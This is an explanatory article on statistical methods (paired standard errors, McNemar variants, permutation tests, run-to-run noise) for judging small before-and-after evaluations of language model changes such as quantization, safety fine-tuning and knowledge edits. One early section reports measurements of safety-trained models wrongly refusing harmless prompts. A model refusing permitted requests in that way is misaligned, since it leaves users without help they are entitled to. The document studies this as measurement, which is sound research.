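# Statistical inference for small paired evaluations of model changes

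## A model before and after a change, scored on the same items

In a paired evaluation of a model change, the original language model and a modified copy answer the same questions, and an analyst compares their scores question by question. Developers need such tests because they usually modify a model between first training it and releasing it. They compress it, train it further, correct facts in it or fix a fault, and any of these steps can harm abilities they didn't mean to change.

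Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare testing a model before and after a change to a medical trial that tests the same patients before and after treatment. Questions that were hard for the original model are usually hard for the changed one too, so the two sets of scores are not independent, and formulas meant for separate groups give the wrong uncertainty. Chance can also greatly affect the scores on a test of only a few dozen questions, and often many of those questions are near duplicates.

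### Three kinds of change

Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at lower precision. Kaya (2026) explains in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that each weight in a 4-bit copy takes one of sixteen values, and the copy is about a quarter of the original's size. The average score can be a poor guide to how much quantization harms a model's answers. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) put 31,275 public questions to a 27-billion-parameter model and its 4-bit copy. The model picks one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 intents a customer has or whether to call a tool. The copy got only six fewer right overall, but 436 answers got worse, so about 430 others must have got better. For a business that acts on the model's choices,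 each of the 436 worse answers is a wrong decision.

A safety fine-tune is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. One side effect is refusing harmless ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured this on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look dangerous on the surface. A distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrongly refused 3% of them before safety training. After three existing safety methods the figure was 30%, 39% and 61%, and after the new method 10%. (A fourth existing method brought it to zero, but that model was only a little safer than the one it started from.)

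The other side effect is weaker reasoning, which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named in *Safety Tax*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of direct refusals. The share of harmful answers dropped from 60% to under 1%, but the model's score fell from 40% to 13% on AIME24, a mathematics competition, and from 59% to 35% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as reasoning performance before safety training minus performance after it, with any negative result set to zero. Setting negative results to zero is harmless in the definition, but if an analyst does it to estimates, lucky gains disappear while unlucky losses remain, so chance alone will look like harm.

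The third change is a knowledge edit, which alters the weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. Editing a political fact may also change what the model predicts about an unrelated musical one, which researchers call a ripple effect. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measure ripple effects on control facts, which the edit did not target. They record how much the log-probability of the model's original answer changes after the edit, but not whether it rises or falls. This suits their purpose of predicting where ripples will occur, but someone deciding whether to release the edited model also needs the direction of the change.

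### Why the tests are small

Good items take a lot of expert work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a benchmark of 338 problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Despite the vetting, Epoch AI had to address errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the benchmark's eight tasks, to get a human baseline for designing machine-learning experiments.

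Many standard tests are small. HumanEval, a widely used programming test, has 164 problems. AIME24 has 30, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. When the smallest model that Sun and colleagues trained went from 30.00% to 33.33% on AIME24, it had solved only one more problem. Tests that a team writes for its own product are often smaller than HumanEval. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) finds almost no guidance on choosing statistical methods for tests of under 100 items, and cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

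The easy way to get more items is to write variants of existing ones. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses an exam of 889 items generated from 25 program templates, or about 36 items per template. The 80 test tasks in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of data-analysis agents, also come from families of templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the same practice in safety testing, where paraphrases increase the number of attack prompts. Even the large corpus that Baser and colleagues assembled, with 11,427 facts, has only 212 prompt formats. Some tests group related questions by design, such as reading tests with several questions about each passage and multilingual tests that repeat each question in many languages. In all these cases, the item count overstates how much information the test provides, because related items carry less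 information than the same number of unrelated ones.

### Items, families and damage

An *item* is one test question or prompt, with a score for the original model and a score for the changed one. A *family*, which statisticians call a cluster, is a group of items with a common source, such as a template, passage, code repository or scenario. Results within a family tend to be correlated.

The *paired difference* is the change in score on one item between the two models. *Damage* is this difference with its sign chosen so that positive means the changed model is worse. For right/wrong scores, an item that goes from right to wrong has damage 1, one that goes from wrong to right has damage −1, and the rest have damage 0.

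A finer measure uses the model's loss on a reference answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. The damage is the rise in this loss, measured in nats. If the probability of the reference answer falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the loss rises by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Damage of 0.1 nats means the answer has lost roughly a tenth of its probability; at 1 nat the probability has fallen by a factor of 2.7, and at 3 nats by a factor of 20. The size of the figure depends on whether a study adds up the loss over the whole answer or averages it over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Kaya reports a rise of 0.144 nats per token for one 4-bit model on the original's own replies, which comes to almost 3 nats over a reply of 20 tokens.

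The running example from here on uses the constructed data below, which did not come from a real model. The data cover 40 items in 8 families of 5. Each entry is the damage to one item, measured in nats over the whole reference answer.

| Family | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Family mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
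| C | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| F | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.40 |
| G | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| H | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The mean damage is 0.235 nats, higher than the median of 0.05, because a few items are badly damaged. Four of the 40 items have damage above 1 nat, three in family F and one in G.

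The same 40 items also have right/wrong scores:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the change | 24 | 6 |
| Wrong before the change | 1 | 9 |

The original model is right on 30 items (75%) and the changed model on 25 (62.5%). Of the six items that went from right to wrong, four are in F, one is in D and one is in G. The one item that went from wrong to right is in B. Changes in correctness do not closely match the damage scores, because a little damage can flip an answer that was barely right to begin with. Family F lost four right answers but has only three items above 1 nat, so at least one answer there flipped with damage of 0.3 nats or less. The item lost in D had damage of 0.2 nats at most.

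### Standard error, interval, coverage and p-value

A different set of 40 items of the same kind would have given different averages. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For n unrelated items, it equals the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, so halving it takes four times as many items. For right/wrong scores with a proportion p right, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The original model's 75% on 40 items therefore has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/40) = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

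A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, built by a rule that should capture the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for large tests. Here it runs from about 62% to 88%, but this assumes the 40 items are unrelated, and items in the same family are related.

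A 95% interval method is meant to capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, but the actual share, called its *coverage*, can be lower. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives an example from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems with many variants per template. As the tested problems came from fewer sources, the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the true spread of results tripled, and coverage fell from 0.99 to 0.54. An analyst with only one data set would have seen no sign of the problem.

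A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the *null hypothesis* were true. The null hypothesis is usually that the change made no difference to accuracy. Kübler and colleagues quantized the attention computation and its memory cache in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and accuracy over several benchmarks dropped by 0.79 points. The p-value was 0.0000169, which means that a change with no effect on accuracy would produce a set of flipped answers at least this lopsided about 17 times in a million. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, which accepts a false alarm in up to 5% of cases where the change has no effect. A p-value is not the probability that the change was harmless, and a large one may only mean that the test had few items.

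### Accuracy on these items or on items like them

All of this presupposes a decision about what the analysis is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the *estimand*. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, AI 800-3), which distinguishes two estimands that evaluators often conflate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

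The estimate can be the same number for both, but the uncertainty differs. Miller's decomposition of the variance makes the reason plain. Let x be an item's long-run average score under one model, σ² the variance of its score when the model answers it again, K the number of times the model answers each item and n the number of items. If the items are independent draws from a wider population, the variance of the mean score is

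$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

The first term comes from the choice of items, since another sample might have been easier or harder. The second comes from variation in the model's answers to the same item across runs. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the first term drops out and enough repeated runs will shrink the interval almost to nothing. For generalized accuracy, the first term remains, and only more items reduce it. The same reasoning applies to a change in a model, with paired differences in place of scores.

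The first term matters more on some tests than on others. NIST's *New Report*, a summary that accompanies AI 800-3, compares two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Other things equal, generalizing beyond the fixed set of questions therefore reduces precision more for the table task. NIST also notes that the common formula, standard deviation over √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

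Two models can therefore differ on the first estimand and not on the second, as NIST notes for some pairs of models tested on GPQA-Diamond. In the running example, suppose each version gives the same answers on every run. Then the changed model is worse on this benchmark by exactly 12.5 points, with no uncertainty. But four of the six lost answers are in family F, and the net loss over the other seven families is one answer in 35. A fresh draw of eight families with none like F might show hardly any loss, and a draw with two such families might show twice the original loss.

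The right estimand depends on the decision. If a contract requires the changed model to pass these 40 items, the right estimand is benchmark accuracy. Usually the items stand in for what users will ask, so the right estimand is generalized accuracy. When items come in families, the phrase "similar questions" could mean either more variants from the same eight templates or items from templates that nobody has written yet. The running example uses the second meaning. It treats the eight families as a sample from a larger population of families and estimates the average damage across that population.

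Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement, distinguishes generalizing to more items drawn the same way from generalizing to the underlying ability, to other task formats and to real use. Narrower intervals help only with the first. If the eight families are all short factual questions, even a narrow interval computed from them doesn't show how the change affected long conversations.

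## Comparing scores item by item

In the running example, the original model gets 30 of the 40 items right and the changed model gets 25, so accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points. The simplest way to find the standard error of that fall is to pretend that each model answered its own separate set of 40 items. The variances of unrelated estimates add, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{40} + \frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{40}} = 0.103$$

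or 10.3 points. The 95% interval would then run from a gain of about 8 points to a loss of about 33, which is too wide to be much use. But both models answered the same items, and an analyst who uses that fact gets a standard error of 6.3 points from the same data.

### How shared items cancel difficulty

For any two scores A and B, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)$$

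The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two models tend to score above their own averages on the same items. The calculation above left this term out.

A simple model of test scores shows why the term matters. Suppose that each model's score on item i is its ability (a or b), minus the item's difficulty h, plus some noise (e or f) that has nothing to do with the other model:

$$A_i = a - h_i + e_i, \qquad B_i = b - h_i + f_i$$

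Subtracting one score from the other gives (a − b) + (eᵢ − fᵢ), so the item's difficulty, h, cancels. If the test contains many hard items, both averages fall by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change. In the variance formula, Var(h) appears once in Var(A) and once in Var(B). The covariance of A and B equals Var(h), so subtracting it twice removes both terms.

In practice, some items are harder for one model than for the other, so some of the difficulty remains. In the running example, both versions are right on 24 of 40 items, a proportion of 0.60. If their results were unrelated, the expected proportion would be 0.75 × 0.625, or 0.469. The covariance is the observed proportion minus the expected one, or 0.131. The variance of the difference on one item is therefore 0.188 + 0.234 − 2 × 0.131 = 0.159, and the standard error of the mean difference is √(0.159/40) = 0.063.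 Calculating it directly from the damage scores, which are six 1s, one −1 and 33 zeros, gives the same answer. Without pairing, the developer would need about 106 items for each model to get the same standard error.

The formula is standard for before-and-after studies. Miller brought it into language model evaluation in 2024, recommending that analysts compute standard errors from question-level differences whenever two models answer the same questions. This requires both models' scores on every item. Someone who has only two published averages and their standard errors has to use the unpaired formula.

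How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores. If their variances are equal and the correlation is ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives the reduction as a third, but 1/6 minus twice 1/24 is 1/12, half of 1/6.) Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests. The correlation in the running example is 0.63. It can be higher between a model and its compressed copy. The counts that Kübler and colleagues published for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a quantized attention computation and cache imply a correlation of 0.81.

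With a standard error of 6.3 points, the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.1 to 24.9 points and just excludes zero. Miller's formula divides the sum of squares by n − 1 instead of n, which raises the standard error to 6.4 points, and the interval then just includes zero. A conclusion that depends on whether the analyst divides by 39 or 40 is not very reliable. The underlying problem is that the interval relies on a normal approximation even though only seven items contribute to the estimated drop.

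### Counting only the answers that changed

To tell which version is better, the analyst has to look at the discordant pairs, the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The example has seven of these, with six losses and one gain. The other 33 items, on which the versions agree, show only how similar the two are.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only these pairs. If the change made no difference to accuracy, a discordant pair is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The number of losses then behaves like the number of heads in seven tosses of a fair coin. In the exact version of the test, the p-value comes straight from the binomial distribution, with no normal approximation. With b losses and c gains, the one-sided p-value is

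$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For six losses and one gain, this is the chance of six or seven heads in seven tosses, which is (7 + 1)/128 = 0.0625. The drop from 75% to 62.5% is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence is weaker than 0.0625 suggests, because the calculation assumes that the seven pairs are independent, and four of the six losses are in family F.

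Natural language researchers knew of the test before large language models existed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) cites a 2018 survey that lists it for paired right/wrong results. Kübler and colleagues adapted the test to compressed models in February 2026. They call the share of discordant pairs that are losses the degradation probability. The changed model is less accurate than the original if and only if this probability is above one half, so one half is the natural null hypothesis.

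They also make the test one-sided, since a developer checking a compressed model wants to know only whether it got worse. This halves the p-value whenever the losses outnumber the gains. It is legitimate if the developer chose it in advance and would not have claimed an improvement had one appeared. Comparing two rival methods usually requires the two-sided test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the two-sided version with 20 made-up instances, on which a new method fixes eight wrong answers and breaks one right one. The p-value is 2 × (9 + 1)/512 = 0.039, and the 11 instances on which the methods agree do not affect it.

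With very few discordant pairs, no result can be significant. Four losses and no gains give a one-sided p of 1/16, or 0.0625, and five give 1/32, or 0.031. So it takes at least five discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to reach one-sided significance at 5%, and six to reach two-sided significance. Every gain raises the bar:

| Gains | Losses needed, one-sided test | Losses needed, two-sided test |
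|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |

Whether a drop in score is significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction, not just on the size of the drop. A net loss of five answers in 40 is a drop of 12.5 points, but its one-sided p-value is 0.031 if it came from five losses and no gains, 0.0625 from six and one, 0.09 from seven and two, and 0.15 from ten and five. The p-value rises because chance can more easily produce a gap of five when more answers change.

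### Exact, mid-p or asymptotic

Several versions of McNemar's test exist, and they often disagree in small samples. The asymptotic version uses a normal approximation and divides the net loss by the square root of the number of discordant pairs. Here that is 5/√7 = 1.89, for a one-sided p of 0.029. The mid-p version subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the exact p-value. The chance of exactly six heads in seven tosses is 7/128, so the mid-p value is 0.0625 − 0.027 = 0.035. The loss is therefore significant at the 5% level under the asymptotic and mid-p versions but not under the exact version.

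Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study with the same problem. Of 21 children who had a stem cell transplant, seven developed overreactive airways and one stopped having them. The asymptotic McNemar test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.034, and the exact test gave 0.070. They then calculated how often each test gives a false alarm at a nominal 5% level, over 9,595 combinations of sample size and probabilities. For 35 to 60 pairs, the false alarm rate averaged 2.1% for the exact test, 3.7% for the mid-p test and 4.4% for the asymptotic test. Over all the combinations, the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5% and the asymptotic test's never exceeded 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test in any situation.

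The exact test is so strict because only a few p-values are possible. With seven discordant pairs, the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.008, for seven losses, and the next is 0.0625. No value lies between them, so a 5% threshold works in practice as a 0.8% threshold. Such a test, which statisticians call conservative, seldom reports damage, so it is not the cautious choice if releasing a damaged model is the more serious mistake.

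The exact version still has an advantage. If the items are independent, its false alarm rate can't exceed the stated level, however few pairs there are. The mid-p test doesn't guarantee this. With exactly seven discordant pairs, a one-sided mid-p test at the 5% level rejects at six or more losses, which a harmless change produces 6.25% of the time. Fagerland and colleagues' reassuring figures are for two-sided tests, averaged over the possible numbers of discordant pairs. For a test of 40 items, the mid-p version is probably the better default, but the analyst should choose before seeing the results.

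In larger evaluations, the versions mostly agree. Kotawala simulated evaluations of 500 items and found that every version's false alarm rate was within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%, though the exact test was about three points less likely than the others to detect a real difference. The versions can still disagree about significance in borderline cases. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, and the p-value was 0.049 in the asymptotic version and 0.054 in the exact one.

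### A quantization case study

Kübler and colleagues tried their test on quantized copies of several models, with up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The Llama model with the quantized cache got 1,241 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 1,042 right that the original had got wrong, so its accuracy fell by 0.79 points (p = 0.0000169). Losses made up only 54% of the 2,283 discordant pairs, but a fair coin tossed that many times would very rarely land so far from an even split.

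Pairing made the drop detectable. If the two accuracies had come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the drop would have been 0.44 points, and the drop would have been 1.8 standard errors. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors. The averages on individual benchmarks did not make the drop clear, because accuracy was unchanged on two of them and slightly up on a third.

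When they pool the questions from all the benchmarks, the smallest significant drop is 0.29 points, for a 70-billion-parameter model on 20,282 questions. That model lost 453 answers and gained 395, which gives a p-value of 0.025. They write that their tests let them confidently attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation. That seems a little strong, since a harmless change would produce such a result one time in 40, and one of their two other ways of combining the benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.076. Another copy of the same model had a drop of 0.20 points and a p-value of 0.063. A drop of about 0.3 points is therefore near the limit of what a pooled test of 20,000 questions can detect in a model of this kind.

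On a 40-item test, damage like the Llama model's would almost certainly go unnoticed. About 9% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, so 40 items would give three or four discordant pairs on average. That is too few for a significant result, even if all were losses.

Kübler and colleagues conclude that items on which the two models agree cost money to run but add no signal. If the change has no effect on accuracy, the variance of the measured drop is the flip probability divided by the number of items, p/N. The chance of detecting a true drop δ therefore depends on δ√(N/p). Removing every item on which the models agree shrinks the number of items to Np, but raises the drop to δ/p and the flip probability to 1. The expression becomes (δ/p)√(Np), which still equals δ√(N/p).

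It's possible to guess which items will flip by running the original model several times and seeing which results vary. The researchers ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers. On 5,604 questions, the result was the same all ten times. The other 6,428 questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that a 4-bit copy produced, and 1,662 of the 1,864 from the copy with the quantized cache.

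This works well for a team that checks dozens of compressed copies of one model, but it has drawbacks elsewhere. Accuracy drops more on the trimmed test than on the full one, so the analyst can no longer report the drop as a change in accuracy on questions of the original kind, as Kübler and colleagues acknowledge. Trimming also removes the items that the original model always gets right. A knowledge edit or a bad patch might break exactly those items, and their failure would surprise users most.

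### Scores with more than two values

Right/wrong scores don't measure how much damage the change did on each item. The running example also records this damage in nats, which several tests can use. The tests have different null hypotheses, but all of them treat the 40 items as independent, which makes the p-values below too small.

| Test | Null hypothesis | One-sided p, running example |
|---|---|---|
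| Paired t | Mean damage is zero | 0.01 |
| Sign | An item is as likely to get worse as to get better | 0.002 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Damage is distributed symmetrically around zero | 0.0002 |
| Sign-flip permutation | Damage is distributed symmetrically around zero | 0.0003 |

The paired t-test divides the mean damage by its standard error. The mean is 0.235 nats, the standard deviation 0.618 and the standard error 0.098, so t is 2.4. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.04 to 0.43 nats. The four badly damaged items raise the mean, but they also raise the standard deviation, which is why this test has the largest p-value in the table.

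The sign test uses only the direction of the damage on each item, so an item that lost 3 nats counts the same as one that lost 0.1. Damage is positive on 20 items, negative on five and zero on the other 15, which are dropped. The calculation is the same as in the exact McNemar test, which is the sign test applied to right/wrong scores, with 20 heads in 25 tosses.

The Wilcoxon test falls between the two. The analyst ranks the 25 non-zero differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Here all five improvements are among the smallest differences, so the positive ranks add up to 282.5 out of a possible 325. Large damage counts for more than small damage, but the 3-nat item would have the same rank if it had lost 30 nats.

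For scores that are not just right or wrong, Kübler and colleagues recommend the permutation test. It gives each difference a random sign and recalculates the mean, many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as large as the real one. The test uses the actual sizes of the differences, unlike Wilcoxon's test, and doesn't need the t-test's normal approximation. They tried it on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, scoring answers by their word overlap with correct ones. For a copy of the model with 8-bit weights, whose average score fell from 59.2% to 58.2%, the p-value was 0.0014. When they converted each score to right or wrong before testing, the p-value rose to 0.047.

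The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a change improves 39 items by 0.1 nats each and damages one by 8 nats. Mean damage is about 0.1 nats, so the model got worse on average, but the sign test and the Wilcoxon test would both give overwhelming evidence that it got better. They would be correct about the typical item, but they don't test the mean, which may be what the developer cares about. The permutation test has a subtler version of this problem. A small p-value is evidence that damage is not symmetric around zero, and this can be the case even when the true mean is zero.

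### Whether flips matter when accuracy holds

By design, McNemar's test shows no significant degradation when losses and gains balance. In the 27-billion-parameter comparison by Blagojevich and Sunderland, 436 answers got worse and about 430 got better, giving a one-sided p of roughly 0.43. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has degraded.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argued that accuracy hides much of what compression does. They compared six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those would have raised the flip figures for multiple-choice tests by 20–40%.

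Gains can nearly balance losses, even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones, because models are less confident in their wrong answers, according to Dutta and colleagues. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave its first choice a probability 0.76 above its second choice when it was right, and 0.43 above when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to overturn the narrower lead. A 4-bit copy of the model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At 60% accuracy, those rates would mean losing 3 points. The model would also change its wrong answers on 5.3% of questions, and if between a third and a half of the new answers were right, it would gain back 1.8 to 2.6 points. Accuracy would then fall by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, although about 5% of answers had flipped between right and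 wrong.

Dutta and colleagues think this matters because users expect a compressed model to be a drop-in replacement for the original. To support the claim that flips accompany worse answers, they used GPT-4 to judge answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to 7.02 in the 4-bit copy. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 with the same method, and they attribute such rises to noise in the judging. If noise can explain a rise of 0.29, a fall of 0.41 on the same 80 conversations is weak evidence. They also read the answers themselves and found the compressed copies worse, though they call that assessment subjective and describe flips as only a warning.

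Kübler and colleagues reply that an unchanged model's answers flip too. When they reran the original Llama model or served it on different hardware or software, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers flipped. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) has a more extreme case. Anthropic's Opus 5 found the flaw in nine of 18 flawed problems on one run and in eight on a second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18. The running example also has seven discordant pairs, but here they split four to three, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.

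A fixed limit on flips can also reject a copy that lost no accuracy and pass one that lost some. Kübler and colleagues set the limit at 5%, following a remark in Dutta and colleagues' paper. One 8-bit copy of the smaller Llama model flipped on 8.7% of questions and would fail, although its 1,106 gains outnumbered its 1,095 losses. An 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model flipped on only 4.2% and would pass, although it had 485 losses and 362 gains, with a p-value of 0.0000134.

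This is a good argument against using the flip rate to detect a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't refute the claim that the model's behaviour changed. The 8-bit copy with balanced losses and gains flipped three times as often as any rerun of the original, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain most of its flips. A second run of the unchanged model on the same items provides a usable null hypothesis for flips, although Kübler and colleagues say there is no principled one. If the compressed copy flips no more often than the original does between runs, its flips are not evidence that its behaviour changed.

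## Variation between repeated runs of the same item

Every calculation so far has used one answer per item from each model. But an item's score can change when the same model answers it again. The damage scores therefore include this variation, called *prediction noise*, as well as the real effects of the change.

Some variation between runs is deliberate. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one that isn't the most probable. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so two runs should match, but they often don't because servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects how the hardware rounds its sums. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) gives an example from a set of school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter model gave the correct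 answer, 26, on three separate runs. Rane then switched on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computation and in theory has no effect on the answer. The new text matched the old for 46% of its length, gained one extra word, and ended with the wrong answer, 13.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, even with greedy decoding. It varied much less with 32-bit arithmetic than with the usual 16-bit arithmetic.

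Agents take many steps to finish a task, so a small difference between runs has more time to grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from coding agents run ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing faults in real software. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points. On 40 tasks of the same kind it would be about 5.3 points, and the gap between single runs of two such agents would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points from prediction noise alone.

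### Dividing the variance

Miller's decomposition of the variance of a mean score has a counterpart for damage. Let δ be an item's long-run damage, averaged over endless runs of both models. Let σ_A² and σ_B² be the variances of a single run's score on that item for the original and the changed model. If each model answers each of n unrelated items K times, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean damage}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2]/K}{n}$$

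Var(δ) is the variance between items, which exists because the change lowers scores more on some items than on others. The rest of the variance is prediction noise. The two models' noise variances add because the randomness in one model's answers is independent of the randomness in the other's. Pairing therefore cancels item difficulty but none of the prediction noise.

In the running example, the variance of the right/wrong damage on one item is about 0.16. With one run per model, we can't tell how much of this variance is prediction noise. The table gives the standard error of the drop in accuracy under two assumptions.

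| Items and runs per model | Prediction noise 0.12, item variance 0.04 | Prediction noise 0.04, item variance 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items, 1 run | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 40 items, 4 runs | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 40 items, 10 runs | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 40 items, unlimited runs | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 160 items, 1 run | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Running each item four times cuts the standard error by a third when prediction noise dominates, but even unlimited runs barely reduce it when item variance dominates. In both cases, testing 160 items once gives a smaller standard error than testing 40 items four times, which takes the same number of answers. Extra runs are therefore worthwhile only when new items are expensive or impossible to get.

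Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out the best number of runs for a fixed budget. Their formula is for one model's score, but the same derivation works for paired differences:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{prediction noise}}{\text{item variance}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new item}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

Here a run means one answer from each model. If a new item costs as much as 12 runs, the best number of runs per item is six under the first assumption in the table and two under the second. In a test described in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), items accounted for about 80% of the variance, and asking every item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new items first.

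When each model has been run once, the paired standard error is valid for generalized accuracy. The observed differences between items already include prediction noise, so the analyst doesn't have to widen the interval to allow for it. An interval for benchmark accuracy requires a separate estimate of that noise, which takes at least two runs.

### Prediction noise in paired comparisons

The most extensive measurements come from Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025, revised 2026). Wang defines prediction noise as above and calls the variation due to which questions happen to be sampled *data noise*. *Total noise* combines the two, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

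Wang's all-pairs method calculates the paired noise for every pair of models with scores on a benchmark. Comparing every model with one fixed baseline would be simpler but would make the noise depend on the choice of baseline. A developer can plot the pairs together to see how much noise is normal on that benchmark before running a new comparison.

Paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large for two training runs that started from the same model. Averaging over runs can therefore make a paired test much more sensitive. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 12 points for a significant result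 without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

Zhou and colleagues found far less benefit from repetition. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, and on average a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

The findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' figure is for single scores and Wang's is for differences between scores. For the median model in the programming study, prediction noise was 0.34 times the item variance. Subtracting one such model's scores from another's doubles the prediction noise but multiplies the item variance by 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their long-run item scores. If ρ is 0.9, the prediction noise in the differences is 3.4 times their item variance, and unlimited runs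 would make the interval 52% narrower than one run per item would.

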